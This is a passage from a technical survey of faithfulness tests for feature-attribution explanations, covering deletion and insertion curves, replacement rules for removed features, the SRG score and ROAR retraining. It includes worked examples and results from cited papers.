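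They propose three additional measures. Sparsity is the map's maximum divided by its mean, after rescaling the values to between 0 and 1. Deletion correlation is the correlation between each removed feature's attribution and the drop in the score at that step. Insertion correlation is the correlation between each inserted feature's attribution and the rise in the score at that step. The next table shows two of these measures for the four-feature model.

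| Attribution | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Sparsity | Deletion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 3.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The new measures depend on the attribution values, but not always in a useful way. Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if the ratio between any two attributions equals the ratio between the corresponding features' effects on the score. The last row is far from calibrated, since its first attribution is only 1.3 times its last, although the first feature contributes ten times as much. Its correlation is still 0.99, because adding a constant to all the values doesn't change the correlation. Sparsity doesn't involve the model's score, so Gomez and colleagues recommend it only alongside other measures.

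On a ResNet50 trained to recognise bird species, six attribution methods had deletion correlations between 0.31 and 0.57 and slightly negative insertion correlations, between −0.12 and −0.04. Gomez and colleagues do not count this against the methods, since they were not designed to be calibrated. They leave it to user studies to determine whether calibration or sparsity helps people who read heat maps.

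### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

After $k$ steps of insertion, the model's input contains only the top $k$ features. Removing features from the full input, least important first, until $k$ are left gives the same input. With the same removal rule, the insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve for the reversed ranking, read backward. The two areas of 0.6875 in the worked example illustrate this. The equivalence does not hold for RISE's version of the tests, because RISE uses black pixels for deletion and blur for insertion.

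For an additive score, the insertion test adds no information beyond the deletion test. In the example, the score of the top $k$ features and the score of the remaining features always sum to 1, so the areas under the deletion and insertion curves also sum to 1. A ranking that does better on one test therefore does better on the other.

This is no longer true when features interact, as they do in the two classifiers from the previous section. One gives 0.9 to a review that contains "superb" or "moving", and the other gives 0.9 only when "not" and "bad" occur together. Both give 0.1 otherwise. For each text, the table compares two poor rankings as words are removed or added one at a time.

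| Text | Ranking | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superb and moving film | superb, film, a, and, moving | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A superb and moving film | film, superb, moving, a, and | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| The film is not bad | not, film, the, is, bad | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The film is not bad | film, not, bad, the, is | 0.34 | 0.50 |

For the first text, the ranking that starts with "superb" does better on insertion, because that word alone brings the score to 0.9. The ranking that starts with "film" does better on deletion, because the score stays at 0.9 until both "superb" and "moving" are gone, and this ranking removes both by the third step. The results are reversed for the second text, where "not" is necessary but not sufficient. Deletion therefore mainly tests whether the top features were necessary for the model's output, and insertion mainly tests whether they were sufficient.

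The same conflict appears in trained networks. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion area on 100 ImageNet images, 0.50 against 0.28 for LRP, but LRP did better on deletion, with 0.014 against 0.044. The insertion areas had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the ranking of the averages may not hold for a particular image. In the bird experiment by Gomez and colleagues, two refinements of Grad-CAM led on different tests for ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ on deletion and Score-CAM on insertion.

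Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar split for models that assign a class to every pixel. A method that masks one grid cell at a time did best on deletion, while a version of Grad-CAM did best on insertion in both datasets. The masking method's result is expected, because it computes its attributions from drops in the same score that the deletion test measures.

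Some of the disagreement seems to come from the shape of the heat maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps, because destroying a few crucial regions is enough to collapse the score, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which add secondary evidence to an almost empty image. With a finer grid, its method's deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. This pattern may not extend beyond images. *TimeREISE* (2022), a study of time-series classifiers, also found opposite results on the two tests, but there the noisy, spiky maps from gradient methods did better on insertion.

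*Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion as the better test because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives the same reason and adds that the first few steps largely determine the area under both curves. The argument has some merit, but both papers propose new attribution methods, and in both the older RISE did better on insertion. Deletion alone also cannot show a user whether the highlighted region was enough for the prediction.

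Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, conclude from the contradictory results that the two tests may not measure the same thing. They propose adding a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image and measuring the loss of accuracy. The plain gradient did best on their test, but the test strongly favours it, because for small changes no direction alters the score faster than the gradient. The word examples suggest a less drastic conclusion, that the two tests answer different questions and it makes sense to report both.

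### Step size, score and stopping point

Testers rarely remove one pixel at a time, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels would then need 50,176 runs of the model for a single curve. Removing 224 pixels per step reduces that to 224. But larger steps hide errors in the ranking. If the tester removes the four features of the worked example in pairs, the deletion scores are 1, 0.2 and 0, and the area is 0.35. Swapping the two most important features doesn't change that area, but with single steps the swap would raise the area from 0.3125 to 0.3625. Areas are comparable only if the tests use the same step size.

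The tester must also choose which number to record. Petsiuk and colleagues use the class probability. An alternative is the logit, the raw number from which the network computes the probability. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has a logit of 6, made up of contributions of 3, 2 and 1 from three features. Removing them in order gives these scores:

| Features removed | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
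| none | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 |

The first removal halves the logit but lowers the probability by less than 0.05, so the most important feature seems to matter least on the probability scale. The features also interact on that scale, although their contributions to the logit are independent. With more than two classes, a class can also lose probability when another class's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. It is safest to record the quantity that the attribution was meant to explain.

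The choice of score depends partly on the task. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) studies models that draw boxes around objects, and measures how similar the model's output on the altered image is to the original detection. Sakib and colleagues average the probability of a class over the region they want to explain. Nielsen and colleagues record accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, which changes only when the model's predicted class for an image changes.

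Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, record how often the predicted label flips as they remove or restore 5% of a text at a time. This reverses the scoring, so a high area is good for deletion and a low area is good for insertion. On three text classification datasets, different methods again scored best on the two tests. With the language model Llama, the best method on deletion was Value Zeroing, which blanks each word's representation in turn and measures the effect. The best on insertion was DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input.

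Finally, the tester has to decide when to stop. Petsiuk and colleagues continue until the whole image is gone, Nielsen and colleagues stop at 45%, and Sakib and colleagues make a single cut at the top 20% of the region. In 2015, Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% because they were not interested in the order of unimportant regions.

The stopping point can decide which method wins. Suppose one method's deletion scores are 1, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0, while another's are 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0. The first method is ahead after one step, but the second wins over the full curve, with a smaller area of 0.34 against 0.39. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case. Integrated gradients caused by far the fastest initial drop, so a test that stopped early would have favoured it, but its curve then levelled off. With 10% of the pixels removed,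 a photograph of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that integrated gradients had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that it recognised as a dog.

### Tests on generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so the sentence it writes has no single class score. One solution is to explain each word separately. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a model that had captioned a photograph "A horse and carriage on a city street". To explain "carriage", they hid parts of the photograph and recorded the probability of that word after "A horse and". That probability can also be the score in a deletion test. The earlier words must stay fixed, or the model might write a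 different sentence without "carriage" in it.

The probability of one word ignores changes among all the others. Huang and Chan instead compare the entire next-token distribution before and after removal. Their measure is the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible token. If a model with only two tokens changes from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.26. If it changes to 0.99 and 0.01, the distance is 0.16, although the model has become more confident in its original choice. The distance therefore shows how much the removal affected the model, but not whether the removed words supported the output. For longer outputs, Huang and Chan repeat the measurement at every fifth generated token and average the results.

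Huang and Chan use these distances in soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, similar to those of Zhao and Aletras. A word's attribution is again the probability of keeping it in the sufficiency test and of removing it in the comprehensiveness test. This is a problem when one method gives higher attributions than another, because the sufficiency test then keeps more words for that method, which makes the output easier to preserve. The table shows results for Llama on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

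| Attribution method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers did better than every established method in the table, apparently because they kept four times as many words as the closest established method.

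To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan fix the expected share of words in advance. They call it $\pi$. If $s_i$ is the attribution of word $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the text has $m$ words, they find the power $\alpha$ for which

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

and use $s_i^{\alpha}$ as the probabilities. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 would keep 1.3 of four words on average. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which keep two words, so $\pi$ is 0.5. For comprehensiveness, $\pi$ is the expected share of words removed. The tester varies $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, plots the results and computes the area under the curve. High values are good for both measures.

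The correction makes the comparison fairer but discards some information about the values. Attributions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce the same curve as those in the example, because one set is the other with every value raised to the same power. Huang and Chan write that methods with good results have well-calibrated attributions, but the test cannot show which of these two sets is calibrated.

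The main experiment used a version of Llama with about eight billion parameters and a version of Mistral with about seven billion. It compared eight attribution methods with random numbers on three classification datasets and two datasets of longer answers. All eight methods did better than random on average sufficiency, and none was clearly ahead. On comprehensiveness, random numbers did better than three of the methods on one model and two on the other.

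Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. On one model it averaged 0.919, compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT. That lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the values were several times higher than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below Value Zeroing and attention weights at 0.57. On the other model, it led the next method by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also chose the number of network layers Grad-ELLM uses by testing several settings on the same measures, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

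The curves also show that the attribution methods did better than random numbers only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, meaning the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need a lot of context for these tasks or the attributions rank the wrong words highest. The second possibility would be serious for users, who usually look only at the few words with the highest attributions.

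## What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature. An image classifier, for example, takes three colour values for every pixel, and no value means "missing", because even 0 is a colour. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that convolutional networks also need an unbroken grid of pixels, so a tester who wants to hide a region has to paint something over it.

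Some models can run on an input with parts missing. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token that records its content and position. The tester can drop some tokens and run the model on the rest. Language models also accept shorter texts, but deleting a word can change what a text means. Deleting "not" from the review "The film is not bad" leaves "The film is bad", a natural sentence with the opposite meaning. The new score therefore does not show how the model would score the review if that word were unknown.

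These are common removal rules for images:

| Removal rule | What the model receives instead of the feature |
|---|---|
| Zero | the value 0 |
| Mean or median | the average or median colour of the dataset |
| Noise | random values |
| Blur | a smoothed version of the same region |
| Shuffling | pixels from elsewhere in the image |
| Training image | pixels from a randomly chosen training image |
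| Inpainting | content made to fit the surroundings, either by a simple algorithm or by a generative model |
| Token removal | nothing, because the model skips the patch |

The same name, such as "zero", can refer to different replacement rules. Many image networks first subtract the dataset's average colour from every pixel, so 0 then means average colour, not black. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a paper on attribution for image classifiers, uses zero in this sense.

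### A linear model with two correct rankings

The model $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ gives a score of 13 at the input (10, 1). Replacing the features with zero, one at a time, lowers the score by 10 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Replacing them instead with their averages in the training data, say 9 and −1, lowers the score by 1 and 6, so $x_2$ matters more. The table shows the deletion test for both rankings.

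| Removal rule | Removed first | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | Deletion AUC (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $x_1$ | 13 | 3 | 0 | 4.75 |
| Zero | $x_2$ | 13 | 10 | 0 | 8.25 |
| Averages | $x_1$ | 13 | 12 | 6 | 10.75 |
| Averages | $x_2$ | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8.25 |

The gradient is (1, 3) and ranks $x_2$ first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (10, 3), which ranks $x_1$ first. A tester who replaced removed features with zero would therefore prefer the product, while one who replaced them with their averages would prefer the plain gradient.

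Neither tester has made a mistake. The features do not interact, and a linear model treats unusual inputs the same as ordinary ones, so the results differ only because the two rules make different comparisons. Replacing features with zero tests what raises the score from 0 to 13, while replacing them with their averages tests what raises it above 6, the score of a typical input. The value of $x_1$ is large here, but it is nearly as large in a typical input.

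In general, replacing feature $i$'s value $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers a linear score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight. The best ranking sorts the features by this quantity, so a method does well if it uses the same reference values as the test. Integrated gradients gives (10, 3) from a baseline of zero and (1, 6) from a baseline of averages, and each gives the best ranking for the test that uses the same baseline. The plain gradient won the test with averages only because of the particular numbers. With averages of (5, 0), the drops would be 5 and 3, and it would lose.

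In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove two propositions about linear models. The first is that when removed features are set to zero, sorting features by weight times value gives the lowest deletion area. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input all produce this ranking. So does RISE, whose attributions are half of weight times value, plus the same constant for every feature.

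In the other proposition, the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it, and Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad then give the lowest deletion area. This is wrong because the noise averages one half, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the expected score. In the example above, adding noise to $x_2$ first raises the score from 13 to 14.5 on average, while starting with $x_1$ raises it only to 13.5. The lowest area comes from starting with the smallest weights, the reverse of the gradient's ranking. The proposition would be correct if the tester subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, every ranking would have the same expected area.

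The corrected result still supports their broader argument. When noise is added to a feature, the best ranking depends only on the weights, but when the feature is set to zero, the best ranking also depends on the input. So the two rules can favour different methods even for the simplest kind of model.

### Changing rankings in trained networks

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give an example with three methods on ImageNet classifiers. They removed features most important first, where a low area is good, or least important first, where a high area is good. (One formula in the first version of the paper swaps these directions, but the main figure and later formulas match the description here.) Removing the least important features first is equivalent to an insertion test with the same removal rule,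 as the previous section explained.

| Removal rule | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | most important | integrated gradients | LRP | gradient |
| Training image | least important | LRP | gradient | integrated gradients |
| Generative inpainting | most important | LRP | gradient | integrated gradients |
| Generative inpainting | least important | integrated gradients | LRP | gradient |

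Changing either the rule or the order of removal moves integrated gradients from first place to last, and changing both returns it to first. LRP is ahead of the gradient in all four rows, so the choice of test does not affect every comparison.

Picard and colleagues ran a larger comparison of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. They used a ResNet50 and 11 removal rules, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels, and images with part of their frequency information scrambled. The methods' ranking on the deletion test varied strongly with the rule. They found similar instability in a vision transformer.

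The choice of filler may matter less when the tester replaces whole patches rather than scattered pixels. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet images, using black, white and two kinds of random filler. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. When they replaced individual pixels in order of importance, τ was sometimes below 0.2, which means that two fillers gave the same order for fewer than 60% of the pairs of methods. When they replaced patches of 14 by 14 pixels, τ stayed above 0.85. All four fillers were crude, so the result does not show that replacing patches would also make rankings from crude fillers agree with those from inpainting.

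In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a different problem, a filler that hid the differences between explanation methods. They tested explanations of a transformer used to find lesions in breast MRI scans. They replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in each scan, or used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all. The table gives the deletion areas for a random ranking and three of the methods they tested. Two of these, gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM, combine the network's attention weights with gradients.

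| Removal rule | Random | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM | Grad-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.352 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.373 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.377 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.412 |

Whether Grad-CAM or gradient attention rollout scores best depends on the replacement rule, but their confidence intervals overlap under every rule, so these reversals mean little. The black filler is a more serious problem, because even the best methods hardly differ from a random ranking when it is used. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural inputs, but that is not the whole explanation. Their black value was far below any intensity in the test scans, so it was unlike anything the classifier had processed before. The white value was just as far outside the range, yet it separated the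 methods better.

### Fillers that mislead and fillers that hide too little

A filler can give a network false evidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test in which testers masked regions of a flatworm photograph. A ResNet50 classified the masked picture as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It made such mistakes whether the masked regions were the most important, the least important or random ones. A photograph with scattered square holes looks a little like a crossword, and the network seems to have used the pattern of holes instead of what remained of the flatworm.

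This kind of error can make bad rankings score well on a deletion test. Randomly scattered holes may confuse the network more than a compact hole over the object, so a random ranking can appear to have placed the important pixels first. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise attributes the falling score to both the loss of information and the isolated pixels that removal leaves behind. The deletion curve measures only their combined effect.

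Other fillers leave the information in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own average colour changed the prediction less than using any single colour for all the segments. The difference grew as the segments became smaller. Small segments are already nearly uniform, so averaging their colours turns the photograph into a mosaic that the network can still recognise.

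Inpainting avoids visible edges, so Samek and colleagues used a simple version of it when they compared integrated gradients with occlusion and LRP. However, it can restore the evidence that the tester wants to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow around it. A faithful explanation would highlight the snow, but the inpainting model would fill the gap with more snow, so the score would hardly change and the explanation would fail the test. If an explanation highlighted the dog instead, inpainting could cover the dog with snow and strengthen the evidence for "husky".

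In another of their examples, one attribution method highlighted scattered pixels and another highlighted a coherent region. A generative model filled both gaps with much the same content, so the two explanations would get similar deletion scores. Inpainting works better when a network relies on an object that can't be inferred from its surroundings, but the tester would have to know that the network relies on such an object before testing the explanation.

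Picard and colleagues therefore require a removal rule to remove the information in a region while keeping the altered image close to the network's training images. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell as the filler covered more of the image. They measured realism by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and the nearest representation of a training image. Among existing rules, those that removed more information also produced less realistic images, and none did well on both measures.

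### Measuring how well the model copes

Blücher and colleagues propose a score called R-OMS ("reference-out-of-model-scope") for comparing removal rules. The tester removes patches in random order, records the probability of the originally predicted class, and computes the area under the average curve. R-OMS is therefore the deletion AUC of a random ranking, which was 0.5 in the four-feature example of the previous section. A high value means the model still predicts the original class from what is left of the image. Blücher and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's outputs on altered images are reliable.

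They track the probability of the original class because the model's confidence in its top class can be misleading. If patches from a photograph of a duck cover most of a dog, a classifier may be highly confident that the image shows a duck. The probability of "dog" will be low, and so will R-OMS.

They then varied one choice at a time. The removal rule had the largest effect on R-OMS, with a typical variation of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037). Generative inpainting gave the highest values. Pixels from a random training image made the score fall steeply because the pasted patches, though natural in themselves, did not fit the rest of the picture.

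How reliable a filler is also depends on the size of the patches. Simple fillers such as the average colour were more reliable with a few large patches than with many small ones, which produce patterns like those on the flatworm. Inpainting was more reliable with small patches, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. The effect of an average-colour patch also depends on how the network was trained, so people cannot predict it by looking at the patch. Such patches quickly confused a standard ResNet50, but a second ResNet50, trained with more extensive alterations of the images, still recognised heavily covered images. Blücher and colleagues infer that the second network had learned to ignore uniform patches.

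R-OMS has a weakness as a measure of reliability, because a rule that put the original pixels back would get the highest possible R-OMS while removing nothing and making the deletion test useless. Blücher and colleagues treat a fall in the score as a loss of reliability, whereas Picard and colleagues treat a fall in the logits as successful removal. In practice a fall usually reflects both lost reliability and successful removal, and neither measure separates them. Generative inpainting may have a high R-OMS because it confuses the network less, because it restores what the tester removed, or for both reasons.

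### Stable insertion rankings

Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave much more consistent rankings than deletion when they changed the removal rule. Their ResNet50 figures cover 14,000 explanations and 11 rules. On this evidence alone, insertion would seem the better test.

An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images made only of filler, it confidently assigned a class to most of them. The filler can therefore favor a class before the tester restores any pixels.

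They suggest that insertion favours whichever method brings the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps, regardless of the filler. This would explain why the rankings agree, but it would mean that the agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. The explanation is plausible, though their experiments do not rule out that some methods really are better at finding regions sufficient for the prediction. The rankings for the vision transformer were less stable, so insertion may not rank methods as consistently on other architectures.

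### Subtracting one area from the other

Blücher and colleagues try to cancel the effect of the removal rule by combining both orders of removal. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

A higher SRG is better, and a random ranking scores 0 on average. In the four-feature example, the correct ranking has areas of 0.6875 and 0.3125, so its SRG is 0.375.

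The subtraction helps because a harsh removal rule lowers both areas. Suppose a mild rule gives areas of 0.9 for removing the least important features first and 0.6 for removing the most important first, while a harsh rule gives 0.4 and 0.1. The SRG is 0.3 in both cases. Each area alone also becomes uninformative at one extreme. Removing the most important features first can hardly lower the score further if random removal already destroys it, and removing the least important first can hardly preserve the score better if random removal barely affects it.

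Blücher and colleagues tested SRG on 100 ImageNet images with 40 combinations of five removal rules, four numbers of patches and two networks. Removing the most important features first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. SRG produced only 7, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's SRG score across the 40 combinations was 0.0005. When LRP's improvement over a random ranking was measured separately for each removal order, the variances were 0.0110 and 0.0128.

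Blücher and colleagues also found that the ordinary deletion rankings agreed best when R-OMS was high. At low R-OMS, the random ranking did better than established attribution methods in both orders of removal, which is good evidence against the harshest removal rules. The agreement at high R-OMS is weaker evidence, because they measured it against the most common ranking, which may not be the right one.

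Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with 12 attribution methods and 10 removal rules. The rankings still depended on the rule, and they judge SRG to be as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from the earlier study's results to its removal rules, which they think removed too little information. This may be only part of the reason, since one of those rules, substituting pixels from random training images, made the score fall steeply. Picard and colleagues also compared more methods, which gave the rankings more ways to change.

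The linear example shows that SRG cannot solve the whole problem. When removed features are replaced with zero, the ranking that puts $x_1$ first has an SRG of 8.25 − 4.75 = 3.5. When they are replaced with their averages, the same ranking has an SRG of 8.25 − 10.75 = −2.5, so the opposite ranking scores higher. Subtracting the areas corrects for how harsh a replacement rule is overall, but not for the different comparisons that the rules make. No way of combining the areas can show which comparison is right.

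Experiments by Blücher and colleagues give some idea of how much a method gains when its removal rule matches the test's. They computed Shapley values with several rules and tested them with simple inpainting. The values computed with the same inpainting had an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with average colours, the worst mismatch, had 0.40. Matching the rule gave a clear advantage, but Shapley values scored higher than LRP (0.35) even with the worst mismatch.

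### A filler made for each model

Picard and colleagues argue that a filler has to depend on the model, because networks differ in what they learn to treat as evidence. They also want it to be independent of the image, so that it cannot put snow back into a snowy scene. To meet both requirements, they search for an image that produces zero activations in the layer just before the network's output. The output layer then receives no information and returns only its fixed biases.

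Many strange patterns might satisfy that condition, so they restrict the search. They treat an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, then fix the strengths at the dataset average and adjust only the positions. This gives the result the general texture of a photograph. The tester then covers removed pixels with parts of this image. The fillers looked very different across networks, even those trained on the same photographs.

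Picard and colleagues report that this filler removed more information than existing rules while keeping the images closer to the training distribution. They concede that the search may not find the best image. Their comparison tests only the quality of the filler, so it does not show that the resulting rankings are more accurate, or that rankings for two networks remain comparable when each network has its own filler.

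### Leaving patches out

For transformers, the tester can avoid fillers by removing tokens. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of their four rules, and it produced the widest gap between the random ranking and the best methods. Blücher and colleagues compared token removal with generative inpainting in a vision transformer and found that class probabilities fell at nearly the same rate and the network's internal representations were similar. They see this as support for inpainting, but the comparison used random patches from many images. It therefore provides little evidence about cases like the husky's, where the surroundings suggest the very evidence that matters.

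Researchers also report results under more than one rule, as Stassin and colleagues recommend. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, either replaces removed regions with the clip's average or drops their tokens. It summarises each test by insertion area minus deletion area, which is SRG under another name. *MambaLIFT* uses average colour in its main comparison and blur in a second. Agreement between rules makes a ranking more credible, while disagreement means that at least one filler is unsuitable or the rules make different comparisons.

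Token removal does not guarantee a reliable score either, because the model must be able to handle an incomplete image or text, and its architecture does not ensure this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this ability a condition of faithfulness for language models, so hiding part of a text is a valid test only if the model saw texts with hidden parts during training.

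## Retraining or adapting the model to incomplete inputs

Many researchers distrust the deletion test because, as Sundararajan and colleagues worried, removing features also produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data. The score might fall for that reason alone, so a fall does not show that the removed features mattered.

A model can lose much of its accuracy because altered inputs are unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced randomly chosen pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet50 trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information a network needs, but the ordinary network could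 not use it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the argument needs restating. They point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall in output. A model whose training data included such altered inputs would be a different model. In their view, the problem is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data the score also depends on accidents such as the random initial weights.

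Their example is a classifier that has learned the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a score of 0.95, but gives the mask token 0.50 when trained from one random initialization and 0.90 when trained from another. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.45 or 0.05, although both versions learned the same thing about the word.

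Either form of the objection suggests the same remedy, which is to make incomplete inputs familiar to the model.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the 10% of pixels ranked highest with the average colour in both sets. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

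The procedure requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues needed about 2,700 to test 18 attribution methods and variants on three image collections, with five training runs per condition. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and left out ImageNet because of the number of training runs.

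Hooker and colleagues included two control rankings that ignore the network. One is random, and the other uses a Sobel filter to rank pixels by the strength of the edges around them. The table shows some of the ImageNet accuracies they reported, in per cent. For the last column, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and retrained the network, so high accuracy is good in that column.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
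|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Hooker and colleagues write that guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal at every level. Their figures support this, with a small exception for guided backpropagation at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help the gradient or integrated gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, did far better than both controls on all three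 collections. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, did too.

The last column makes these results harder to interpret. Keeping the top pixels from SmoothGrad-Squared worked no better than keeping random ones. With guided backpropagation, the new network was more accurate than with randomly chosen pixels, both when the researchers kept the top 10% and when they removed the top 90%, leaving the bottom 10%. The top and bottom pixels can hardly both be the informative ones, so the new network probably learned something from the pattern of removed pixels.

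### What a retrained network can show

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That holds only if the original network used the information in those pixels.

ROAR measures which features hold information about the correct label, which is the same as faithfulness only for a model that uses that information. A two-pixel example adapted from Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, shows the difference. The correct label always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second pixel. A faithful attribution ranks that pixel highest, but removing it does not lower a retrained model's accuracy, because the new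 model predicts the label from the first. An attribution map that ranks the first pixel highest for every model gets the best possible ROAR result, even though it contains no information about any of them.

Redundant features cause another problem. If every positive review contained both "superb" and "moving", a classifier retrained without "superb" would learn to use "moving". Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) explains that a later variant, recursive ROAR, recomputes the attribution after each removal. Once "superb" is gone, "moving" can rise to the top of the ranking. But this method tests a series of attributions, and a user normally sees only the first.

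### Class information in the shape of the holes

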